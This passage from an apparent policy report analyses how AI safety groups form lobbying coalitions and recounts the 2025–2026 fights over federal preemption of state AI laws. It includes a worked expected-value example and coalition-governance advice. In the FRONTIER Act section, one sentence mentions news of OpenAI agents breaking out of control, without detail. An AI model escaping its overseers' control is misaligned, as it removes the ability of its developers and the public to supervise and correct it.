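The predicted chance of getting through committee rose from 52 to 84 per cent as the score rose from 0 to 7, a range that covers all but the most extreme bills. Bills could reach 7 in more than one way. A bill on energy efficiency for poor households reached it with 51 letters, mostly from one type of organisation (N was 1.6). A bill to exempt small poultry farms from inspections reached it with only 23 letters because they came from a wider range of organisations (N was 3.2).

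The 32-point difference is between a bill with many varied supporters and a bill that scores 0 because it has no letters at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Cohen and colleagues also measured the range of types separately from the number of letters, and the predicted chance then rose from 40 to over 99 per cent, but that scale also starts with bills that had no letters. The statewide figures account separately for whether a bill had any support, which makes them a better guide for a coalition that already has a dozen supporters and is deciding whether to seek different kinds. They suggest a modest gain.

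In the climate study, small organisations mattered most when powerful ones were absent. When no major lobbyist wrote in support, a bill's predicted chance of getting through committee rose from 42 to 86 per cent as the score went from 0 to 7. When ten or more did, the score made no difference. An AI safety group with little money could therefore benefit from collecting letters from nurses, pastors and small software companies on a bill that no large organisation has endorsed. If several large unions and trade associations already support the bill, the same work will probably achieve less.

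### Allies in both parties

A coalition can include many kinds of interest group and still be aligned with one party. Unions, environmental charities and civil rights groups want different things, but a Republican senator may see them all as Democrats. Partisan breadth therefore needs to be measured separately from the variety of interests in a coalition.

In *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld (2017) developed a measure of a coalition's partisan diversity for American health policy. They identified the 171 most active organisations in the field and asked 95 congressional staff which ones they dealt with regularly and which they found reliable. An organisation's partisan score was the number of Republican staff who named it in both answers minus the number of Democratic staff who did. A coalition's partisan diversity was the standard deviation of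 its members' scores, which measures how far those scores typically were from the coalition's average.

The researchers then interviewed a representative of each of 74 coalitions and asked which members were its leaders, with or without a formal title, to try to separate members that do the work from members that only lend their names. Each extra point of partisan diversity raised the odds that a member was a leader by about 30 per cent. The average coalition included about 14 of the 171 organisations, and between three and four of them were leaders. One more point would raise the share of leaders from about 25 to 31 per cent, and partisan diversity varied by more than eight points across coalitions.

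Heaney and Leifeld think organisations put more effort into bipartisan coalitions because they expect those coalitions to succeed. An executive at a business association told them that the association avoided coalitions tied to one party because control of Congress changes hands. Other kinds of diversity, such as mixing rich and poor organisations or citizen groups and professional bodies, had no clear relationship with effort. This complicates one of Junk's explanations for her results, that members of diverse coalitions work harder when an issue is crowded. In American health policy, at least, bipartisanship seems to have encouraged more effort than a diversity of interests did.

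The study measured effort, not success. It also relied on one person's opinion of who led each coalition, and that person may have noticed contributions from unexpected partners more.

Members also did more when they already knew each other from other coalitions, although this result held only when the analysis controlled for how many coalitions each had joined. Together with the California figures on previous cooperation, it suggests that AI safety groups should start working with unlikely partners before they need them. Most of these groups are young and have little history with churches or unions. A joint letter on a minor bill would achieve little directly, but it would give the partners some experience working together before a major bill comes up.

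Dwidar found no sign of these benefits of partisan breadth in federal rules. The most likely reason is that agency staff do not run for election. They have to write a rule that works and that a court will uphold. A comment from a hospital and a patients' charity may help them do both, but knowing that one signatory is friendly with Republicans and another with Democrats does not. Heaney and Leifeld predicted that agencies with little exposure to electoral pressure would be indifferent to bipartisan coalitions, and that more exposed agencies would attract them.

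Congress is the institution most exposed to partisan pressure, because members worry about who will attack them for a vote and most bills need support from both parties. A Republican who supports an AI safety bill can cite a conservative group's endorsement to defend the vote in the next primary, while another endorsement from a liberal group may make the vote harder to defend. Heaney and Leifeld cite the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law on medical research, as a recent case in which coalitions that spanned both parties helped. They also expected such coalitions to become more valuable as the parties moved further apart.

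Party leaders, however, may dislike seeing their usual allies work with opponents, and an organisation that depends on those leaders for access could lose more than it gains from a bipartisan coalition. Cohen and colleagues describe research by Geoffrey Lorenz on more than 4,700 bills in Congress between 2005 and 2014, which found that coalitions from many industries and causes did more for a bill's chances in committee than large or wealthy ones. That finding is about the kinds of interest in a coalition, and neither Lorenz's research nor the study of health coalitions tests whether bipartisan coalitions get more bills passed.

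The weak result from rulemaking is still a poor reason to avoid bipartisan coalitions in Congress, because it probably arises from agency officials not facing voters, and members of Congress do. The value of a partner from the other party depends on whose votes are needed. An AI safety group with mostly Democratic friends should probably work hard to find a conservative one if it wants a federal law, but it doesn't need one to comment on how a federal agency defines an "incident". California is somewhere in between. Democrats have held a majority in the State Assembly for nearly 30 years, so a bill can pass there without any Republican votes, and an ally from another kind of interest group that moderate Democrats trust may be worth more than a Republican.

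### Partners with money

Cooperation helped poorer advocates in Junk's study, and she describes it as an alternative currency to money. Across all the advocates, higher spending was not reliably associated with more perceived influence. Dwidar's work suggests that cooperation only partly substitutes for money, since richer coalitions had more influence on federal rules than poorer ones. Poor organisations may do much better together than alone and still do worse than a coalition with a rich member.

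Each major lobbyist that wrote in support of a climate bill raised the bill's odds of getting through committee by a factor of about 1.2. A coalition of small organisations could reasonably value one such endorsement more than several more letters from other small organisations.

But rich partners can bargain hard because they gain less from cooperating. Besides the better image or return favours that Junk mentions, they may want changes to the proposal. Those changes could be a major loss for an AI safety group, especially if the rich partner is an AI company. A company can offer lobbyists, technical experts and proof that the rules are workable, but in return it may ask the group to drop the duties that would constrain it most. Small groups also have reason to fear that a powerful ally will take over the campaign.

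### What researchers have not tested

Political scientists know more about why organisations join coalitions than about what the coalitions achieve. For their 2025 review, Pritoni and colleagues searched for articles on lobbying coalitions from 1985 to 2023. For their detailed comparison of results, they chose the question of why groups join, on which they found 77 tests in 16 articles. They left the effect on influence to future research, noting that the findings conflict and that the effect seems to vary with size, diversity, the policy issue and the type of institution.

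Researchers also define coalitions differently. Of the 80 articles in the review, 59 required members to coordinate in some way, 12 counted everyone on the same side, and six required a formal organisation. The same bill can therefore have a coalition behind it under one definition and none under another. If forty organisations send similar letters without talking to each other, California's records count them as a coalition, but most researchers in the review would not. The California figures are therefore little help to an organiser deciding whether a weekly meeting is worth holding.

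The review covered only articles in English and left out books, which excludes some of the longest studies of unlikely alliances. Most of the research is about the United States and the European Union, with one article each on Canada and Australia. More than half of the articles are statistical studies of many cases, and experiments have only recently begun to appear. Researchers could show legislative staff the same AI bill with different lists of supporters, which would separate the effect of who supports the bill from the effect of its popularity. This wouldn't measure how much harder a diverse coalition is to run.

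### When another partner is worth the cost

In practice, new partners change a coalition's proposal, but studies of breadth mostly treat the proposal as fixed and examine whether a broader coalition helps it pass. The following invented example shows how a group can weigh the support partners bring against the provisions they remove.

An AI safety group has drafted a state bill with ten provisions. The group has divided 100 points among them according to how much it thinks each would reduce the danger from advanced AI. Three organisations are willing to join: a union whose members include construction workers, a network of churches, and an association of small software companies. Each will support the bill only if it objects to none of the provisions.

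| Provision | Value to the safety group | Union | Churches | Software association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety plans | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety tests before release | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licences for training the largest models | 20 | No | Yes | No |
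| Liability for severe harm | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Age limits for chatbots | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice to workers before AI replaces them | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Money for a state testing laboratory | 3 | No | No | Yes |

The union objects to licences, which might slow the building of data centres, and would rather spend the laboratory's money on retraining. If it joins, eight provisions remain. The churches then remove liability and the notice to workers, which leaves six. The software association accepts only three of those.

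If the safety group also estimates the bill's chance of passing with each set of supporters, it can multiply that chance by the value of the remaining provisions to get the campaign's expected value.

| Coalition | Provisions left | Their value | Chance of passing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group alone | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10.0 |
| With the union | 8 | 77 | 20% | 15.4 |
| With the union and churches | 6 | 66 | 30% | 19.8 |
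| With all three | 3 | 25 | 60% | 15.0 |

The union and the churches are worth having in the coalition. The software association doubles the bill's chance of passing but still makes the campaign worth less, because it removes the audits and tests. This cuts the bill's value from 66 to 25. To make up for that loss, the association would have to multiply the chance of passing by 66 ÷ 25, or about 2.6, bringing it to 79 per cent. By the same reasoning, the union only had to raise the chance from 10 to 13 per cent.

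Counting provisions would have given a worse answer, because the union and the churches each remove two, but the safety group loses 23 points by adding the union and only 11 by adding the churches. The order in which partners join can also mislead. If the software association had joined first, it would have cut the list from ten provisions to four, the union would have removed one more, and the group would have seemed to lose nothing by adding the churches. Comparing whole coalitions is safer than measuring what each new partner takes away.

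The group also has options besides accepting or refusing a partner. The union might tolerate licences if the churches tolerate the notice to workers. That would restore the value to 87 and raise the expected value to about 26 if the chance of passing stayed at 30 per cent. Or the software association might agree to stay neutral in exchange for an exemption for small companies. If its neutrality raised the chance to 45 per cent without removing anything of value, the expected value would be almost 30, twice as much as with the association's full support.

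The chances of passing are the least reliable numbers in any such calculation, and people who have spent months courting a partner are likely to overestimate what it adds, so they should try several figures. In this example, including the association is a bad choice at a 60 per cent chance of passing and still a slightly bad one at 75. The values assigned to the provisions can also be wrong. If legislators would strip out the audits and tests anyway, as happened to the audits in California's SB 53, the list of six is really worth 26 points, and almost nothing is lost by including the association.

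The calculation also depends on how crowded the issue is. On a technical bill that draws little attention, the churches might not raise the chance of passing, and then giving up even 11 points would be too much. A very weak law can satisfy legislators for years or give advocates something to build on, and the group should decide which outcome it expects before agreeing to a list of three.

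## Blocking a law and passing one: the fight over state AI laws

The largest AI coalition so far formed in 2025 to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. It was a blocking coalition, meaning its members agreed on what they opposed but had no shared proposal, and it won twice that year. In 2026, two members of Congress offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding some state laws, and much of the coalition opposed the offer. Several AI safety groups also opposed it, even though the rules addressed the dangers that concerned them most.

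### The ten-year moratorium

On 14 May 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Republicans had put the clause in President Trump's budget bill, which then passed the House. The clause contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Markup reports that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, and that the clause threatened 20 existing laws in California alone.

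The opposition was broad partly because many different kinds of law were at risk. A Senate Commerce Committee page lists rules on deepfakes in political advertisements, the right to sue over AI-generated sexual images, and controls on state governments' own use of AI. Laws protecting performers from digital copies might also have been lost. Nearly every one of these laws mattered to people who had no particular interest in the others.

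Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and about 260 state lawmakers objected. So did more than 100 consumer and children's groups, conservative commentators, the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. AI safety groups were a small part of this alliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group with ties to the Public First election funders, worked on a petition with the children's charity Common Sense Media. The charity's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, defending state rules on transparency, young people online and artists' rights, which were concerns that most of the other opponents could share.

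Ted Cruz of Texas took charge of the moratorium in the Senate, where a budget bill needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Senate rules exclude clauses from such bills if they have little to do with the budget, so Cruz made the moratorium a condition of federal grants for AI and broadband. According to Axios, this backfired. The new grants came to $500 million, but opponents warned that a state with AI laws could lose its share of the entire $42 billion broadband programme. The warning also drew more scrutiny from the parliamentarian, the official who advises the Senate on its rules.

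Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, then agreed with Cruz on a weaker version that would last five years. Campaigners quickly said it contained a loophole that would strip away Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, in a proposal to delete the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

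### What decided the vote

The 99 to 1 vote makes the victory look easier than it was. Once Cruz had lost, Republican senators gained nothing by going on record for an unpopular clause. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats were united, so the moratorium's opponents needed four Republicans to win. The Markup credits a small Republican rebellion, whose members worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

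The rebels' reasons are harder to establish. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America attributed the result to pressure from a wide range of organisations, but his own was one of them. The order of events gives his account some independent support. Blackburn accepted the compromise, then abandoned it after campaigners attacked it for what it would do to Tennessee. But she had opposed the moratorium from the start and might have changed her mind without them.

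The two arguments with the clearest evidence of influence both warned senators about harm to their own states. One was that a state could lose broadband money, and the other was that it could lose laws it had already passed. Republican governors and attorneys general were in a good position to make these arguments to Republican senators. Nothing in these accounts suggests that fear of losing control of AI changed a vote, and AI safety groups got the result they wanted largely because others wanted it for different reasons.

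### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. On 19 November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and often carries unrelated measures. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard.

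Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that the defence bill was not the best place to preempt state AI laws. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to the proposal's lack of a meaningful federal standard, which kept people as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders united against it. Towards the end of the fight, Nathan Leamer, whose organisation shares backers with Leading the Future, endorsed a federal framework that would have seemed far too expansive six months earlier. Transformer predicted that the industry would have to start from that position next time.

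Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), Alan Butler argues that an executive order alone cannot block the states. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has contested each of the administration's moves.

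Pressure from outside Congress may still have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The old law was already controversial, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason. But a coalition that is good at pressuring senators has little influence over a federal lawsuit, and winning in Congress did not end the fight over state AI laws.

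Blackburn's next move showed how little the moratorium's opponents had agreed on. In March 2026 the White House published a plan for a national AI law, and she put forward her own bill, which combined preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). She had objected to overriding state laws without getting anything in return, while other members of the alliance objected to overriding them at all.

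### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the push for preemption in the House, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had helped defeat the moratorium. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had persuaded her that Congress needed to act. On 4 June, she and Obernolte published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft.

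Under the discussion draft in Congress, companies that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Licensed auditors would inspect them every six months, with full access to records and staff, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules.

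Much of this resembles the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the rule-writing power would make a large difference. California's law lets a company comply with a safety plan that has almost no content, and Bullock cites xAI's brief, general plan as an example. Federal officials could set a minimum standard for these plans. Illinois requires audits, but the company picks and pays its auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licences.

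In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use the models, and general laws on subjects such as privacy and consumer protection would remain in force. The federal audits and transparency rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Nobody could say exactly which state laws would be blocked. Bullock pointed out that no existing federal law used the phrase "specifically regulating", and that courts tend to judge a state law by its effect more than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on certain meat sales because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which was a federal matter. A state rule for children's chatbots could be overturned for a similar reason if companies could obey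 it only by training their models differently. Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet written, because if AI became visibly more dangerous in 2027 or 2028, states would be unable to respond with new rules for developers.

The campaign against the deal began before the draft was public. On 21 May more than 40 organisations that had spent a year fighting preemption sent Trahan a letter, which the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published. The AI safety groups Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed it, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, Greenpeace USA, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The signatories urged her to leave the negotiations and say publicly that she would not support any federal AI bill that preempted state law. They also offered to help her write a federal law without preemption.

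On 1 June ARI announced advertisements in Trahan's district. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* reports that they asked residents to call her and sign a petition. According to Leicht, the ads did not mention AI safety and repeatedly alleged links between preemption and civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. ARI argued that Trahan had many ways to pass federal safeguards without sacrificing state protections for children, civil rights and privacy.

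These groups remained opposed after the draft was published. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Carson calls preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, which are his group's main concerns. He still opposed it, partly because states had done more for child safety and consumer protection.

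Within two weeks, 203 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter asking Congress to reject the preemption clause. ARI helped to organise the letter, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Senator Michael Moore's office, 2026). Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, gathered more than 130 organisations against the draft. Two technology trade associations backed it, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), but the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for discussion.

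### Why opponents agree more easily than supporters

Suppose an AI safety group prefers the Trahan-Obernolte draft to existing state laws, and prefers both to a moratorium. A parents' group prefers existing state laws because the draft might cancel a rule on chatbots, but it also ranks the moratorium last. The two groups can fight the moratorium together without discussing what should replace it. When the draft appears, they want opposite votes on it, even though neither has changed its mind or misled the other.

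The difference between blocking a bill and passing one grows with the size of the alliance. Any organisation that dislikes the bill, for whatever reason, strengthens a coalition to block it. To help pass a bill, an organisation has to prefer the whole text to existing law, including the parts that other members asked for. If each of ten organisations had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others, the chance of all ten accepting it would be about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Real allies influence each other and can amend the text, so their chances should be better, but agreement still gets harder with each new member.

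Defections also do more harm to a coalition proposing a law than to one blocking a law. If one opponent of a moratorium loses interest, the others carry on with one fewer signatory. But a member of a proposing coalition that dislikes a new clause may start campaigning against the bill, and the coalition then loses that member's contacts.

Legislative procedure also makes it easier to block a law than to pass one. The moratorium's opponents were defending existing laws, so a stalemate was enough for them. A federal safety law has to pass committees and both chambers and then be signed by the president, and concessions that satisfy one ally may lose votes at a later stage. For example, Trahan could have added child safety rules to win over the parents' groups, but technology companies and some Republicans might then have decided that preemption wasn't worth accepting those rules.

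Allies also expect loyalty. Parents' groups and unions helped AI safety groups save state laws on catastrophic risk. A safety group that then gave up state laws on chatbots in return for audits of the largest developers would probably find those partners less helpful next time. This is a good reason to honour an alliance, but doing so gives partners who care little about catastrophic risk a say over which safety laws the group can support.

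A safety group can limit the problem by being careful about what it signs. If it opposes only a particular moratorium, it can still consider a later offer. But the May letter asked Trahan to reject preemption in any federal AI bill, whatever else the bill contained, so safety groups that signed it could hardly bargain over the draft two weeks later without contradicting themselves.

### The arguments over the June draft

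The safety groups that rejected the draft expected a better offer later. Leicht, who disagrees with them, describes their reasoning fairly: states were passing more laws and voters were becoming more concerned about AI, so the industry would have to concede more each year to get preemption, and an early deal would waste that advantage. Many supporters of preemption also feared that delay would weaken their position. At an event in May, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

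The safety groups' strategy depended partly on keeping the alliance together. They had little reason to think they could win alone, so they would need the unions and children's groups again if the industry pushed for another blanket moratorium.

Leicht thinks the harm outweighed the benefit. He accepts that the draft would probably have failed anyway, so he does not blame the safety groups for its failure. But he worries that legislators who care about catastrophic risk and dislike most technology regulation may avoid the subject after seeing what happened to Trahan. He also thinks the alliance suits a strategy of delay and cannot easily switch to another.

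Bullock took a position between these two. He judged the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it preempted too much. He proposed that federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replace only the state rules on those same subjects. He expected most AI safety groups, and some other opponents such as child safety advocates, to support that or at least stay neutral.

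He also warned that refusing every deal had a downside of its own. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought the government might have been right about the danger, but that it was improvising with powers designed for other purposes and would keep doing so without a law.

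Whether waiting was wise therefore depends partly on how soon the worst dangers arrive. Growing public concern may well produce a stronger law in 2028 than in 2026. But a safety group that expects companies to lose control of their systems before 2028 should accept a weaker law now, while a group worried mainly about chatbots or copyright might reasonably wait.

### The narrower bill

The next offer came within seven weeks, on 23 July, when Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. It kept the safety rules from their draft but had a much narrower preemption clause. States could not add new duties for AI developers on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, but their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection would survive. The bill was close to the exchange Bullock had recommended. In *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office, he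 calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

Other critics softened their opposition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had signed the May letter, called the bill meaningfully better than the draft and a step in the right direction, although it still preempted some state laws. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft because of its preemption clause but now backed the bill, according to an *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. Leicht thought the bill was worth trying to pass.

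These reactions count against the strongest version of Leicht's argument. Some members of the alliance could move from blocking to bargaining once the bill left their partners' laws alone, and Trahan had come back with a better bill instead of giving up on the subject. But her office chose which comments to publish, and the nine organisations it quoted in July included no union. Praise from AI policy specialists doesn't show that the wider alliance would help pass the bill.

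It is also unclear which kind of pressure improved the text. The sponsors credited seven weeks of comments from experts and campaigners. Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but offered to help fix it, which was probably more useful to the sponsors than an advertisement. The advertisements and letters may still have convinced them that the draft needed to change. News of the OpenAI agents' breakout came in the week the sponsors introduced the bill, too late to explain much of the redrafting.

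Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes but wanted more. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objects that preemption would begin at once, while the federal system of auditors would take years to set up. The bill also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, so states would permanently lose their powers in those areas. Companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, although the government could then halt it. Drafters can answer these objections to particular clauses more easily than a demand for no preemption at all.

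The bill nevertheless stalled that summer, which can happen in Congress even without a coalition working to block it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors had split their original draft into separate bills to suit the House's committees. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November.

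### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption". The federal law would set a minimum, overriding state laws that protect people less and leaving more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version also requires disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

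The table shows how the terms changed over eighteen months.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later five | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Three years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Similar rules, and a power to halt dangerous models |
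| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Full text not published | More incident reporting, and checks on AI that builds AI |

By waiting, the safety groups that turned down the June draft have secured a better proposal, but none of the proposals has become law yet. Each one offered safety groups more than the one before or took less from the states, and the latest comes close to what the signatories of the May letter wanted. However, the most generous proposal came from a Democrat whose party had just won an election, and her Republican partner had not agreed to it.

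Floor preemption suits the alliance because its members can keep every state law they value, but for the same reason it gives companies much less of what they were paying for. A developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, and might have to go to court to learn whether a state law counted as more protective. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association estimates preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

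A compromise closer to the July bill may be easier to pass. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes broad preemption but told a panel on 1 December that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. States would keep their authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Butler, on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections in a national law. A federal law that strong might satisfy many of the alliance's members, but the industry would be harder to persuade.

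Trump's executive order remains in force, and the Justice Department can keep suing states. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that Congress probably cannot enact a different AI policy without the president's signature. Even if all 56 Democratic senators supported her, Trahan would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. She would then have to persuade Trump to sign the bill, which its Republican co-author has not yet accepted.

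## Setting up a coalition: members, rules and commitments

The May 2026 letter to Lori Trahan left the AI safety groups that signed it with little room to bargain over her draft. A joint letter is the simplest kind of coalition, but its organisers still have to decide who writes it, who may sign and what a signature means. A coalition meant to last for years also needs leaders, money and a way to settle arguments.

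### From a joint letter to a standing body

| Form | What members do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Joint letter or declaration | Read a text and lend their name to it | Control over who else signs, and some freedom to argue the opposite later |
| Working group | Send someone to regular meetings, share information and divide up tasks | Staff time, and some privacy about their plans |
| Standing body with staff | Choose leaders, follow agreed rules and often contribute money | Some independence, since the body can act in their name |

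About 45 per cent of the social, racial and economic justice coalitions that Maraam Dwidar studied were informal arrangements that came together once or a handful of times. In Convergence, she writes that these tended to do worse than coalitions with lasting rules on membership, leadership and decisions. Two of her examples of lasting coalitions are the Alabama Coalition for Immigrant Justice, which has six member organisations, and the Campaign for Better Health Care, which has 300. Both have their own staff and a clear mission, which Dwidar thinks helps coalitions plan far ahead and learn from each campaign.

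Success may also create structure, because a coalition that wins attracts donors who will pay for staff, while one that loses may dissolve before anyone has written any rules. The article also doesn't report how much better the structured coalitions did. The alliance against the moratorium on state AI laws won twice in 2025 as a loose collection of letters and petitions, but its members only had to oppose a proposal. A coalition that wants to pass a law has to respond to amendments, sometimes within hours, so it has more need of a rule about who may respond on its behalf.

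Two American projects, the Declaration and the Coalition, have confusingly similar names but took very different forms. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the Declaration and helped to found the Coalition, but an organisation can sign the Declaration without joining the Coalition.

| | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Pro-Human AI Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | 4 March 2026 | 15 September 2026 |
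| What it is | A text of 33 principles under five themes | A standing body with five workstreams |
| Who takes part | 313 organisations and more than 900 individuals | More than 50 organisations |
| Who runs it | FLI | A chief executive, an executive director and a steering committee of five organisations |

### Whom to invite

ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025) concludes that organisations join a coalition when they expect the gains in money, information or political contacts to outweigh the compromises and the loss of independence. The consultancy carried out this review of research for the Public Welfare Foundation, which was exploring coalitions for criminal justice reform. Organisations are also more willing to join if they trust the other members from earlier work. Personal contacts therefore matter a great deal. In a study of Win Without War, an American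 coalition against the invasion of Iraq, the networks of five people explained which organisations took part.

New coalitions tend to inherit the membership and habits of old ones, which is a drawback of relying on contacts. Research on politically divided communities found that only one political side joined local coalitions, especially early on. An AI safety group whose staff know mostly Democrats could easily build a Democratic coalition without meaning to. It would do better to ask someone conservatives already trust to make introductions.

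Max Tegmark, one of the founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), spent months talking to possible participants, and FLI held a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. In January 2026, it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not who said it.

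Because of the secrecy, nobody could turn down the invitation over another name on the list, or face angry supporters before there was a text to defend. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly the participants agreed, for instance, that companies should not exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots. But FLI had chosen the guests, so their agreement is weak evidence of how unions or churches in general would have voted.

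A growing coalition can't rely on personal contacts to vet every new member. The Global Health Technologies Coalition, which campaigns for research on medicines and vaccines, found that as it grew, its members' priorities diverged, which slowed it down. It advises agreeing on founding principles early and requiring new members to apply, so that the coalition can check whether they share those principles. An AI coalition could ask applicants whether they would accept preemption under any conditions and whether they take money from AI companies.

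### Whether to admit companies

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry to New Orleans. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen this was deliberate. At other events she had watched corporate interests take over the discussion "by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities".

FLI had done the opposite in 2017, when it held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now lead rival AI companies, all endorsed them. By 2026 Anthony Aguirre, another of FLI's founders, was complaining that former colleagues were racing each other to build human-level AI and putting shareholders before safety. The principles did not prevent the race, but they would probably have failed no matter who wrote them, because nobody could enforce them. They are better evidence against relying on voluntary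 principles than against inviting companies.

An AI company can bring expertise and credibility to a coalition, but as a member it can also remove a duty it dislikes from a draft bill before any legislator sees it. Its other political activity can embarrass its partners too. If a coalition admitted Anthropic, for example, opponents would bring up its funding of Public First.

A coalition can get some of the benefits of including AI companies by writing its text without them and then inviting them to endorse it. Endorsers can accept or refuse the text but can't change it. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* now lists Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, among its best-known signatories, although the industry was not represented at the New Orleans meeting. One of the principles he signed is that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them, which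 might have been removed if the companies had been at the meeting.

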